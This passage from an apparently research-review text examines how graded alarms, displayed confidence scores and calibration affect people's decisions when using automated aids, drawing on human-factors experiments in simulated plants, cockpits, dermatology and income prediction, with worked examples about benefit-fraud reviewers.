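| Three-stage | Red | 0.88 | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 0.29 | 52 | 12 |
| Four-stage | Red | 0.88 | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 0.50 | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 0.18 | 34 | 1 |

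Students with the binary alarm ignored 30 of its 68 alerts, but could only guess which ones to ignore. Those with graded alarms ignored 40 alerts with three stages and 39 with four, mostly the weaker ones. Students made the most wrong decisions with the binary system, fewer with three stages and the fewest with four. Wiczorek and colleagues attribute the improvement to a drop in needless repairs. They found no significant difference in misses, which they consider the more dangerous mistake, or in how well the students ordered chemicals.

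The response counts allow a rough check of these results. If students chose at random among alerts of the same colour, those with the binary alarm would make about 22 needless repairs and miss 13 faulty containers among the alerts, for 35 mistakes in all. The figures would be about 11 and 12 with three stages (22 in total before rounding), and 9 and 9 with four stages (18 in total). By this estimate, misses would also fall, but by less than needless repairs, and an experiment with about 15 people per group could easily fail to detect this smaller drop.

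### More levels or a better threshold

The students with the four-stage alarm treated amber much like red and yellow almost like green. Wiczorek and colleagues pointed out that these students may have treated the four stages as two. If so, they benefited from a better-placed threshold, and a binary alarm with that threshold might have worked just as well.

The arithmetic supports this suspicion. Suppose an ideal reasoner sees only the alerts and counts both mistakes as equally bad. With the original binary alarm, this person should ignore every alert, since most are false, and will miss all 30 faulty containers. With three stages, the person should repair only the red ones, which leads to 2 needless repairs and 16 misses, a total of 18 mistakes. The fourth stage does not reduce this total, because amber containers are as likely to be sound as faulty. A binary alarm with its only threshold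 at 1.0 also leads to 18 mistakes, 11 needless repairs and 7 misses, if the person repairs everything it marks red. As with the scores in the previous section, the extra detail is worth nothing to a person with no other evidence, provided that the single threshold is in a reasonable place. (A later section discusses how to find the best place for it.)

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey made this comparison with human participants in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, published online in 2019. They tested the same three systems and a stricter binary alarm, whose threshold matched the middle one of the four-stage system. They measured performance by computing a joint d′ from the final decisions of person and alarm together. Only the four-stage system and the stricter binary alarm improved joint d′ over the original binary alarm. The three-stage system did not, although it had reduced mistakes in the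 earlier experiment.

The stricter binary alarm also led to the fewest joint misses of all four systems, even though its higher threshold makes the alarm itself miss more faulty containers (7 in 100 by the table above, compared with 1 for the original). The students in the first experiment ignored so many of the original alarm's alerts that they probably missed about 13 more faulty containers. An alarm that misses 7 can still be safer if people act on nearly all of its alerts.

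But lowering the threshold can also help, as Wickens and Colcombe found in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). Their student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. For 12 pilots, the binary alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms across 80 aircraft. For another 12, a lower threshold produced 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The second group detected conflicts much more accurately (d′ of 3.38 versus 1.89) and also kept the cursor closer to the target. The two alerting systems had similar sensitivity, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why the pilots' performance differed so much.

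Each pilot also used a version with an amber level for aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, where conflicts were hard to judge. The amber level brought no general benefit. Pilots using it tracked the cursor slightly worse at the higher threshold, and detected conflicts less accurately at the lower threshold when tracking was difficult. This is evidence against a third level in that cockpit display, but the amber signal depended on distance, so it differed from an alarm graded by confidence.

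The two results on thresholds may be compatible, because in both experiments people did better when about 70% of alarms were true. Zirk and colleagues raised the PPV to that level from 43%, and Wickens and Colcombe lowered it from nearly 80%. Manzey and colleagues found that people with no other evidence act on almost every alarm at that level. Two small experiments on different tasks can't establish 70% as a target, and many real systems could not reach it without missing most emergencies. If only 1% of the containers were faulty, the four-stage system's red alert would have a PPV of about 14%, compared with 88% in the experiment. Wickens and Colcombe also warn against extending their result to systems with far more false alarms.

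### When people can check for themselves

Some reviewers can check an alarm for themselves, as when a benefits officer reads a file or a security guard opens a bag. Manzey and colleagues studied how the ability to check changes people's response to a binary alarm, in four experiments with 256 students. They used the same kind of simulated chemical plant, and the alarm had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. They varied how many containers were faulty to produce PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

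The 56 students in the first experiment had no way to check an alarm. Of the 35 who faced PPVs of 0.5 or below, 16 ignored nearly all alarms, 16 responded to only some, and three responded to nearly all. At PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9, most students responded to almost every alarm.

In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. As a result, students made better decisions when the alarm was less trustworthy. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1, but only 82% at 0.7, where they more often acted without checking. Checking left less time for the other task. At PPVs of 0.5 and below, students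 completed about 61 chemical orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

Green lights can also be wrong, and students who could check them soon noticed. They checked almost none when 98% of green lights were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct.

The third experiment nearly doubled the time a check took, to about 14 seconds, and its 60 students checked only slightly less. The fourth went back to the shorter check but gave another 60 students an extra task. These students ignored most alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and acted on most of them without checking at 0.7. The extra task seems to have reduced checking more than the longer check did. For an office that relies on human review, this suggests that a reviewer's total workload matters at least as much as how easy it is to open a file.

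In two cases, Manzey and colleagues would not let people who cannot check an alarm decide whether to override it. If more than half of the alarms are true, they see no real need for a person in the loop, because people act on nearly all of those alarms anyway. If fewer than half are true but a miss would be disastrous, they recommend binding instructions to respond to every alarm, like those for pilots whose collision-avoidance system gives an alert.

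When people have time to check only some cases, graded alarms can help them choose which ones, while the stricter binary alarm can't. Suppose a worker in the 100-container example can check 18 containers, and a check always reveals the truth. With the four-stage system, the worker can check the 18 amber containers, repair the red ones and let the rest go, which leads to 9 mistakes. With the binary alarm set at 1.0, the worker has to pick 18 of the 34 red containers at random to check, which leads to about 12 mistakes. Without any checks, both systems lead to 18 mistakes.

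This works only if people focus their checks on the amber cases. The students in the second experiment checked most alarms even when 90% were false, so people with a graded alarm might also check the yellow ones. Some evidence suggests that people can be more selective. In *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008), 40 students on a simulated flight decided which engine alarms to acknowledge. Acknowledging an alarm gave them more information about the engine. They chose more accurately with likelihood alarms than with binary ones, particularly when malfunctions were rare.

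Grading seemed to do harm in one study, Zhou's (2026) *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*. Graduate students had nine seconds to search each X-ray image of a bag for weapons and other forbidden items. An automated aid marked suspicious objects and showed a message, which was either "Danger" or "Safe" in the binary version. The graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for when the aid was less confident. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

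At 90% reliability, the aid alone had a d′ of 2.56. Students scored about 11% higher than the aid when they used its binary messages, but averaged only 1.87 with the graded messages. If misses and false alarms were equally common, a d′ of 2.56 would mean getting 90% of images right, and 1.87 would mean about 83%. The students could have matched the aid by treating "Danger" and "Warning" as a yes and the other two messages as a no, so they must have overridden it on the wrong images. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion at a level of reliability where following the aid would have worked well.

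Each reliability group had only six students, so a few people could have produced much of this difference. Zhou recruited 21 students and analysed data from 18, but explains only one of the three exclusions. That man was excluded because his accuracy fell below the aid's, which Zhou took as a sign that he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. But the study's main finding about graded messages was that average performance fell below the aid's, so excluding people for this could bias the results. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable systems and binary ones for more reliable systems. The study gives little support for using graded alarms in less reliable systems, because the two formats did not differ significantly at 70% or 80% reliability.

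### Which figure to give people

A colour can show that one alert is more likely to be true than another, but not how likely either one is. The designer could add one of several percentages. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three of these in a study of 60 participants, who kept a drifting circle on target while looking for people in photographs from simulated drones. A binary detector helped them, and they could switch screens to inspect the photographs. In 50 rounds, the less reliable of the detector's two versions gave 13 true alerts and 11 false ones, missed 2 threats and correctly gave no alert 24 times.

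One group learned the detector's overall success rate, which was 74%. The second learned its predictive values, which were that 54% of its alerts were true and that it was correct 92% of the time when it gave no alert. The third learned that it detected 87% of threats and gave no alert in 69% of the rounds without one. All these figures come from the same four counts.

The participants who knew the predictive values made the best use of the detector's silence, leaving the photographs unchecked in 84% of the silent rounds, compared with 47% for those who knew the overall rate and 38% for those who knew the share of threats detected. The last group also had the lowest total scores across both versions of the detector. The groups detected threats about equally well, so the difference in scores came from the tracking task, which people neglected while inspecting photographs.

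Du and colleagues had not told participants the base rate, which the last group would have needed to work out the PPV. Only 54% of alerts were true, so someone who took 87% to be the chance that an alert was true would have been far off. Du and colleagues note that hit rates are often easier to obtain than predictive values. A developer can measure a hit rate before selling a system, but the buyer may have to measure the PPV where the system is used.

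## Confidence scores shown beside a prediction

The percentages that Du and colleagues gave participants described the detector as a whole, so they were the same for every photograph. Many systems can also show a confidence score for each case, which is the probability the system assigns to the label it outputs. With a threshold of 0.5, an application with a fraud score of 0.2 is labeled "no fraud" with 80% confidence, and confidence never falls below 50%.

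Showing a confidence score beside a prediction might lead people to follow confident predictions more often than doubtful ones, and it might make their final decisions more accurate. The first effect can occur without the second.

### Better-placed trust, same accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, measured the two effects separately. They gave 72 people recruited online profiles of people from the 1994 US census and asked them to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as occupation and years of education, and showed how many in ten people with each attribute earned more than that. After 20 practice rounds, participants judged 40 profiles. For each one, they first made a prediction on their own, then chose between it and the system's. They earned 5 cents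 for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

Half the participants also saw how many times out of ten the system was right about similar people. These figures were well calibrated. Zhang and colleagues gave each participant eight profiles from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. The 40 profiles therefore included more doubtful cases than usual, and the system was right on 75% of the 40. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own.

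People who saw no confidence score switched to the system's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw the score switched much more often when it was above 80% and, if anything, less often when it was below 60%, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. People also failed to outperform the system when its confidence was low, although Zhang and colleagues had expected them to.

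This is probably because the same profiles were hard for both the participants and the system. Participants were less accurate than the system in every confidence band, including the lowest. A person with no other information therefore did best by always accepting the system's answer, and no confidence score could improve on that policy.

Participants who were not already doing this could gain only a little by switching more often in the confident cases. Suppose a participant is right on 80% of the profiles in the top band, the system is right on 95%, and the two make mistakes independently. They will disagree on about two of the eight profiles. If seeing the score leads the participant to switch every time instead of half the time, it adds about 0.6 correct answers out of 40, which a study of this size could easily fail to detect.

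Zhang and colleagues also tried to give half the participants an advantage by using a model that lacked marital status, the most important attribute, and pointing out to these participants that they had this extra information. This did not significantly change how often people switched, and showing confidence still did not improve accuracy. The model was right on 83% of test cases without marital status and 84% with it, so the other attributes probably conveyed most of the same information, leaving participants with little private information in the sense used earlier.

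### Adding recall and explanations

*Why not both?* (2025), a study by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute, used the same census data but raised the income cut-off to $100,000 to allow for inflation. It reports 120 participants in the abstract and 112 in the methods section. One group saw only the model's prediction, a second also saw its confidence, and a third saw both plus the model's recall, or hit rate, for each income class. A fourth saw all of this and charts of how much each attribute had influenced the prediction. Everyone judged 16 profiles, first alone and then with the model's help. The researchers chose profiles on which the model was right 75% of the time.

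People who saw only the prediction and its confidence rated their reliance on the model about 19% higher when confidence was high than when it was low. In the other three groups, these ratings barely changed with confidence.

All three groups that saw confidence scores finished significantly above the model's 75% accuracy, and the prediction-only group did not. The researchers concluded that showing uncertainty was enough to improve accuracy. But these tests compared each group with the model, not with the other groups, and some groups were more accurate than others before they had any help. People improved significantly on their own first answers in only two groups, those who saw the prediction alone and those who saw it with its confidence, and the average improvement was largest in the prediction-only group.

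With only two possible answers, changing an answer either corrects a mistake or makes one. In the prediction-only group, 70% of changed answers were right, compared with 67% for people who also saw confidence, 58% for those who also saw recall and 59% for those who saw everything. The samples are small, but they also give no sign that the extra information helped people choose when to change an answer.

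Showing people the model's recall affected how often they switched to its prediction. When people in the third group, who saw recall figures, were unsure and the model was confident, they switched in 89% of cases if it predicted an income below $100,000, where its recall was 91%. They switched in only 41% of cases if it predicted a higher income, where its recall was much worse. In the group without recall figures, the rates were 60% and 57% respectively.

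The researchers treat recall as a guide to how far people should trust each kind of prediction. But recall measures how often the model correctly identifies members of a group, which, as with Du and colleagues' detector, differs from how often its predictions are right. Suppose the model's recall is 91% for lower earners and 50% for higher earners, and half the people it judges are higher earners, as in this experiment. It would be right in about 85% of its "more than $100,000" predictions and only 65% of its "less than $100,000" predictions. On these assumptions, which may not match the hand-picked profiles, participants put more trust in the "less than $100,000" predictions even though they were less reliable.

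The charts helped people understand the model. In a quiz afterwards, 64% of those who had seen the charts could name the attribute that mattered most in a particular case, and nobody in the other groups could. But the people who had seen the charts were no better than the others at spotting wrong predictions.

Displayed confidence can improve decisions, although it did not measurably do so in Zhang and colleagues' task. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments with calibrated estimates of uncertainty for each case. People made better decisions with these estimates than with predictions alone, and the benefit held for several ways of presenting the probabilities.

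### Percentages and frequencies

Some people may not know how to use a confidence percentage. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without training in skin cancer diagnosis to judge whether 15 marks in photographs of skin were benign or cancerous. Participants first answered without help, then saw the system's answer and gave a final one. One group saw no confidence score, and the other three saw the system's raw confidence as a percentage, its calibrated confidence as a percentage, or its calibrated confidence as a frequency. Raw confidence averaged 88% on these images. Calibrated confidence averaged 80%, which matched the system's accuracy of 12 out of 15.

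People who saw frequencies switched more often as the system's confidence rose, but confidence had no detectable relation to switching for people who saw either kind of percentage. This result needs repeating, because each format had only about a dozen users and the analysis seems to have treated their repeated decisions as independent. In *Why not both?*, which used percentages, people's ratings of their own reliance did follow the percentages shown. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with computer teammates, confidence did not strongly predict switching.

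The frequency format also changed the numbers, as well as the wording. For a calibrated confidence of 72%, people read that the AI would predict 72 of 100 similar samples to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. Cao and colleagues got the 51 by multiplying 100 by 0.72 twice. By this formula, confidence levels of 60% and 90% produce final counts of 36 and 81, which widens the gap from 30 to 45. People may have responded to the larger differences rather than to the use of frequencies.

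No format for the confidence score reduced overreliance. When a person's first answer was right and the system's was wrong, the person switched to the wrong answer in 8 of 18 cases with no confidence score, 12 of 24 with raw percentages, 14 of 23 with calibrated percentages and 12 of 21 with frequencies. The differences are not significant, but the counts are too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

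The system's three mistakes help explain this. Most participants had initially judged two of these images correctly, but the system's raw confidence in its wrong answers was 94% and 82%, so someone guided by confidence would have been more likely to adopt the mistakes. On the third image, the raw confidence was only 64%, which was a useful warning, but 88% of participants had made the same mistake themselves, so most could not have corrected it.

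Participants' final answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 53% before they saw the system's answers and 80% for the system itself. Most of their remaining mistakes (215 of 249) were false alarms, some of which may have reflected deliberate caution. Under the override rule, a person should reject a "benign" label given with 72% confidence if they think a missed cancer is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

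### Seven diagnoses and three kinds of help

Doctors have more relevant knowledge than the volunteers in these experiments. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) tested 302 people from 41 countries. Of these, 169 were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the rest were trainee dermatologists or general practitioners. The participants chose among seven diagnoses for images of pigmented skin marks, first alone and then with one kind of help from a neural network.

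When the network showed a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Accuracy did not improve when it showed only the probability that the mark was malignant, or when it retrieved similar images with known diagnoses. A malignancy probability of 84% could help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy, but it doesn't distinguish one kind of cancer from another. People took about 17 seconds to use the similar images, compared with 5 for the seven probabilities, and they tended to ignore the images as the test went on.

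The participants paid attention to the probabilities. They changed their diagnosis more often when the network gave its first choice a much higher probability than theirs, and when they kept a diagnosis that differed from its first choice, it was usually the network's second or third. How much the probabilities contributed to the 13-point gain is less clear, because the experiment had no version that showed only the most likely diagnosis. The network alone was right on about 80% of a public test set, so showing its first choice without probabilities might have produced much of the same improvement.

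Tschandl and colleagues also tested faulty advice on 155 of the participants, by rearranging the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came out on top. With normal advice, the median change in accuracy was a gain of 9.5%. With faulty advice it was a loss of 6.3%, and even experts were susceptible. They could all still see the image, but that did not protect them from a wrong answer presented with high probability. (A later section covers misleading confidence in more detail.)

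The network is now six years old, and later studies have confirmed that such systems can help doctors. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024) pooled 12 studies with 67,700 evaluations and found improvements at every level of training, the smallest among dermatologists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists did 2.8 percentage points better with an AI that explained its answers than with one that didn't. Neither paper isolates the effect of showing confidence scores.

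### Confident accusations of lying

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' result. Its 373 participants read short accounts of events such as car accidents and rated whether each was true, from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). Each account appeared beside a rating on the same scale from a supposed lie detector. The detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others.

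The higher the detector's confidence, the further participants' ratings were from its own, especially when it classified an account as a lie. Loconte and colleagues interpret this as an aversion to highly confident predictions, but the scale produces part of the pattern. A person who rated every account 0, without reacting to the detector's predictions, would be 5 points from a low-confidence lie classification and 45 points from a high-confidence one.

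The table shows estimates of the ratings people gave for accusations, calculated from the reported average gaps. The estimates assume that the detector's ratings averaged the midpoint of each range.

| Detector's confidence in the accusation | Detector's rating | Participants' rating, 89% detector | Participants' rating, 54% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | −5 | +3 | +1 |
| Poorly confident | −15 | −3 | +1 |
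| Moderately confident | −25 | −10 | −3 |
| Confident | −35 | −9 | −7 |
| Very confident | −45 | −19 | −6 |

People's suspicion rose with the accurate detector's confidence, but by much less. With the poor detector, their suspicion changed only slightly, which was sensible.

Participants using the accurate detector still did worse than the detector alone. Loconte and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. It was 0.90 for the detector alone and 0.76 for the participants using it. The participants had evidently reversed many correct classifications. Those who thought they were better than the detector at spotting lies tended to depart further from its judgements.

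The researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so the levels could not have helped participants decide which classifications to reverse. A low-confidence accusation from the accurate detector was as likely to be right as a high-confidence one. Participants also did not know what would happen to anyone they accused. A person who thinks a false accusation is more than about eight times as bad as a missed lie should reject even an accusation that is 89% likely to be right. Loconte and colleagues mention the social harm of false accusations as one possible reason for participants' caution.

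### When a score leads to better overrides

A displayed score can improve overrides only if the reviewer's own answer is better than the system's in some cases and the score helps the reviewer find those cases. Suppose two reviewers, Clara and David, use a calibrated system with equal numbers of cases in five confidence bands. Each reviewer is right 65% of the time when working alone.

| System's confidence | System right | Clara right | David right |
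|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 50% | 80% |
| 60–70% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| 70–80% | 75% | 65% | 65% |
| 80–90% | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| 90–100% | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| All cases | 75% | 65% | 65% |

Clara finds the same cases hard as the system does. She does best by following it every time, with or without a score, which makes her right 75% of the time. David is most accurate on the cases where the system is least accurate. Without a score, he can't tell which cases those are, so he too does best by always following the system. With a score, he can use his own answer in the two lowest bands and the system's in the other three, which makes him right 81% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' participants resembled Clara. A benefits officer who has documents that the system never had might resemble David.

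The score helps David only if it accurately identifies doubtful cases and he acts on it. If he switched equally often at every confidence level, as the people who saw percentages did in Cao and colleagues' experiment, the score would not help him.

Some specialists have different strengths from the systems they use. In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024), dermatologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and of other marks that were diagnosed correctly. Where the dermatologists were least confident, their balanced accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing, and the algorithm's was 75%. Where they were most confident, theirs was 90% and the algorithm's was 82%. The algorithm's confidence was only weakly related to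 theirs, so a doctor and an algorithm could each help with some cases that are difficult for the other.

It can be hard for a reviewer to combine a confidence score with their own judgment, even when both are informative. Suppose a system shows 70% for a group of patients, and 70% of them do have the disease. The disease might be present in 90% of the half that the doctor also strongly suspects, and in 50% of the other half. The score is calibrated for the whole group but too low for the first half and too high for the second, and the doctor has to work out how to adjust it.

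*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played an online card game with an AI's help. The researchers varied how closely the AI's confidence aligned with the players' confidence in their own predictions, and players tended to make better decisions when the alignment was closer. Adjusting the AI's confidence so that it was also calibrated at each level of the players' confidence improved both the alignment and the decisions. To make this adjustment in an office, the system would need to record the reviewer's own confidence before showing its score.

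## When the displayed confidence is wrong

A wrong confidence score can mislead even a reviewer who reasons perfectly. Suppose a reviewer of benefit applications applies the override rule, counts both mistakes as equally bad, and assumes the displayed confidence is correct. Each flagged application comes with a bank letter that divides the odds of a fault by four.

| System | Confidence shown | Flags that are right | Reviewer's estimate after the letter | True chance of a fault after the letter | Reviewer's decision |
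|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% | 90% | 69% | 69% | Keeps the flag, correctly |
| Overconfident | 90% | 70% | 69% | 37% | Keeps the flag, wrongly |
| Calibrated | 70% | 70% | 37% | 37% | Overrides, correctly |
| Underconfident | 70% | 90% | 37% | 69% | Overrides, wrongly |

With the overconfident system, 63% of the flags the reviewer keeps are wrong, and with the underconfident one, 69% of the flags the reviewer overrides are right. A miscalibrated score can still be useful to a reviewer who knows how to correct it. For example, a reviewer who knew that "90%" meant 70% would avoid trusting the score too much.

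### Measuring and repairing calibration

To measure calibration, researchers group cases by their scores and compare the average score in each group with the share of cases that turn out positive. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Another measure, reliability, averages the squared gaps, and a value of zero means perfect calibration.

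A developer can repair a model's calibration without retraining it, by rescaling its scores to fit cases with known outcomes. One method raises the odds to a fixed power. A power of 0.5 turns an overconfident 90% into 75%, and a power of 2 turns a cautious 70% into 84%. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies this method to a neural network that classified images of white blood cells with about 94% accuracy but gave overly cautious probabilities. Rescaling reduced the network's reliability error from 0.036 to 0.005, which is equivalent to a typical gap shrinking from 19 percentage points to 7, without changing any classification.

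Recalibration can fail when new cases differ from the ones used to do it. As in the Amsterdam calculation in the first section, a lower base rate can leave scores much too high. An office that knows the new base rate can correct for this easily. But if fraudsters change their methods, or a new form changes what applicants report, the office will need outcomes from recent cases to recalibrate the system.

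### Whether people notice

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice miscalibration. They asked 126 people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw a system's answer and confidence, then gave a final answer. The system was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People working alone were right about 65% of the time.

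After ten practice photographs without feedback, participants said whether the system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident system and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one answered correctly. Random guessing would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Most people thought the confidence was appropriate.

In a second experiment, a message told another 126 people whether the system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned after each practice photograph whether their final answer was right, and saw the system's overall accuracy after practice. This time 32 of 42 people recognised underconfidence and 31 of 42 recognised overconfidence. About a quarter still got it wrong, even though the message had given them the answer.

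Everyone then judged 30 more photographs without feedback. The table shows how often people switched to the system's answer and how many percentage points their accuracy improved over their first answers.

| System | Switched, no help | Switched, with help | Accuracy gain, no help | Accuracy gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 40% | 45% | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Calibrated | 57% | 59% | 11.9 | 12.5 |
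| Overconfident | 70% | 46% | 7.2 | 8.0 |

The help made people much less willing to follow the overconfident system. They accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice, so their accuracy did not significantly improve. They followed it less than other participants followed the calibrated system, although the two systems were equally accurate.

People seem to have lost trust in the system's answers as well as in its confidence scores. On a seven-point scale, trust in the overconfident system's predictions was 5.2 without help and 4.4 with it, and trust in the underconfident system's predictions was 5.0 without help and 4.4 with it. The drop for the underconfident system is hard to justify, because its answers were better than its scores suggested. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge a computer much as they judge a coworker, and see overconfidence as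 arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

The wording of the message may also have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that shows 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real system's gap was 10 points. A participant who subtracted 20 points from an average score of 80% would get 60%, below the accuracy of people working alone, and might reject advice that was worth taking. A more useful message might have given the actual correction, such as "when this system shows 80%, it is right about 70% of the time".

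### Confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering alone, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, labeled with high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on half the puzzles, compared with about 26% for people in a pilot study.

The researchers called the AI calibrated on a puzzle if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI was calibrated and by 2 points on puzzles where it was miscalibrated.

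The table shows each kind of advice separately, with percentages calculated from the reported odds. The percentages for wrong advice cover people whose first answer was right, and those for right advice cover people whose first answer was wrong.

| Advice | Confidence shown | People whose final answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | High | 32% |
| Wrong | Medium | 7% |
| Wrong | Low | 12% |
| Right | High | 35% |
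| Right | Medium | 59% |
| Right | Low | 86% |

Showing low confidence in correct advice did the most harm by this measure. It left 86% of people with a wrong answer, compared with 35% when correct advice was shown with high confidence. Showing high confidence in wrong advice led about a third of people to abandon a right answer.

These results are strong evidence that people follow displayed confidence, but they do not measure how much an organisation would gain by recalibrating a system. Calibration is normally measured across many cases, so a well-calibrated system is still wrong in 10% of the cases where it shows 90% confidence. Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those mistakes as miscalibrated. A system could avoid this only if it could identify its wrong answers in advance. The size of the difference also depends on the puzzles, because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same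 order with the same advice. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that learning or differences in difficulty could have affected the results.

### Learning to correct the numbers

People can learn to correct a miscalibrated confidence score if they get enough feedback. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 participants watched one-second animations of coloured dots. An AI then gave its answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, and participants judged whether the AI was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. Participants learned immediately whether each judgement was correct.

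The AI was right half the time in all four versions. In the standard version, it was usually right when its confidence was above 50%. That cut-off was about 75% in the overconfident version and 25% in the underconfident one. In the reversed version, the AI was usually right when its confidence was low.

| Version | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
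| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did about as well with the overconfident and underconfident versions as with the standard one. But 44% of those who used the reversed version never learned to use it well by the researchers' criterion, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers modelled the learning with an equation like the one developers use for recalibration:

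log-odds that the AI is right, as the person sees it = b + w × log-odds of the displayed confidence.

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. After each trial, the model compares the person's estimate with what happened and adjusts both numbers in proportion to the error. In the overconfident version, the average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and the average w rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. With these values, a person who sees 60% confidence would at first think the AI is about 70% likely to be right, but only about 32% likely after 50 trials.

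Participants in Li and Yang's study practiced with feedback on only ten photographs, which may have been too few. People in the dots experiment had more practice and a signal that was easier to learn from than most real systems could provide. The AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. Participants had no evidence of their own to weigh against it. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

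### When reviewers don't see the outcome

In many offices, investigators check the flags that reviewers keep, but overridden flags may go unchecked, as they did in Amsterdam. If the system is overconfident, reviewers will send too many sound applications for investigation, but they can learn from the results to discount its scores. Reviewers using an underconfident system will override too many correct flags and may never learn that those flags were correct.

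In lending, by contrast, a bank can see whether a customer defaults only if it grants the loan, as Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) note in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*. If a system exaggerates the risk of default and loan officers reject everyone it flags, they will not find out which of those customers would have repaid.

Reviewers may also see too few mistakes to learn from. Participants in the dots experiment saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 trials. At the London cameras' 2024 false-alert rate of 2.1%, an officer would need to see about 1,200 alerts to see 25 false ones. At 12 alerts per deployment, as in Ilford, that would take about 100 deployments. It seems more practical for an organisation to check a random sample of cases and recalibrate the scores for everyone than to expect each reviewer to learn how to correct them.

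### Aligning the system's confidence with the reviewer's

Even a perfectly calibrated score can lead a sensible reviewer to a worse decision. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person who acts on a case would also act if either the system's confidence or their own were higher and everything else stayed the same. They prove that in some situations no decision rule that fits this assumption is optimal, even if the system is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence is informative.

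Suppose a system gives 300 applications a fraud score of 70% and another 300 a score of 80%. The 70% scores are based on employment records, which the reviewer knows nothing useful about. The 80% scores are based on strange bank balances, which the reviewer can often explain from letters in the file. The reviewer's suspicion is therefore informative only for the applications scored 80%.

| System's score | Reviewer's suspicion | Applications | Faulty |
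|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Low | 150 | 105 (70%) |
| 70% | High | 150 | 105 (70%) |
| 80% | Low | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| 80% | High | 200 | 180 (90%) |

The 70% and 80% scores are both perfectly calibrated. If a needless investigation is twice as bad as a missed fault, the reviewer should investigate when the chance of a fault is above two-thirds. When suspicion is low, this means investigating at a score of 70% but not at 80%. A reviewer who assumes that a higher score is always a stronger reason to investigate will never find this rule. If a missed fault counts as 1 and a needless investigation as 2, errors total 280 under the best rule and 295 under the best rule this reviewer could find.

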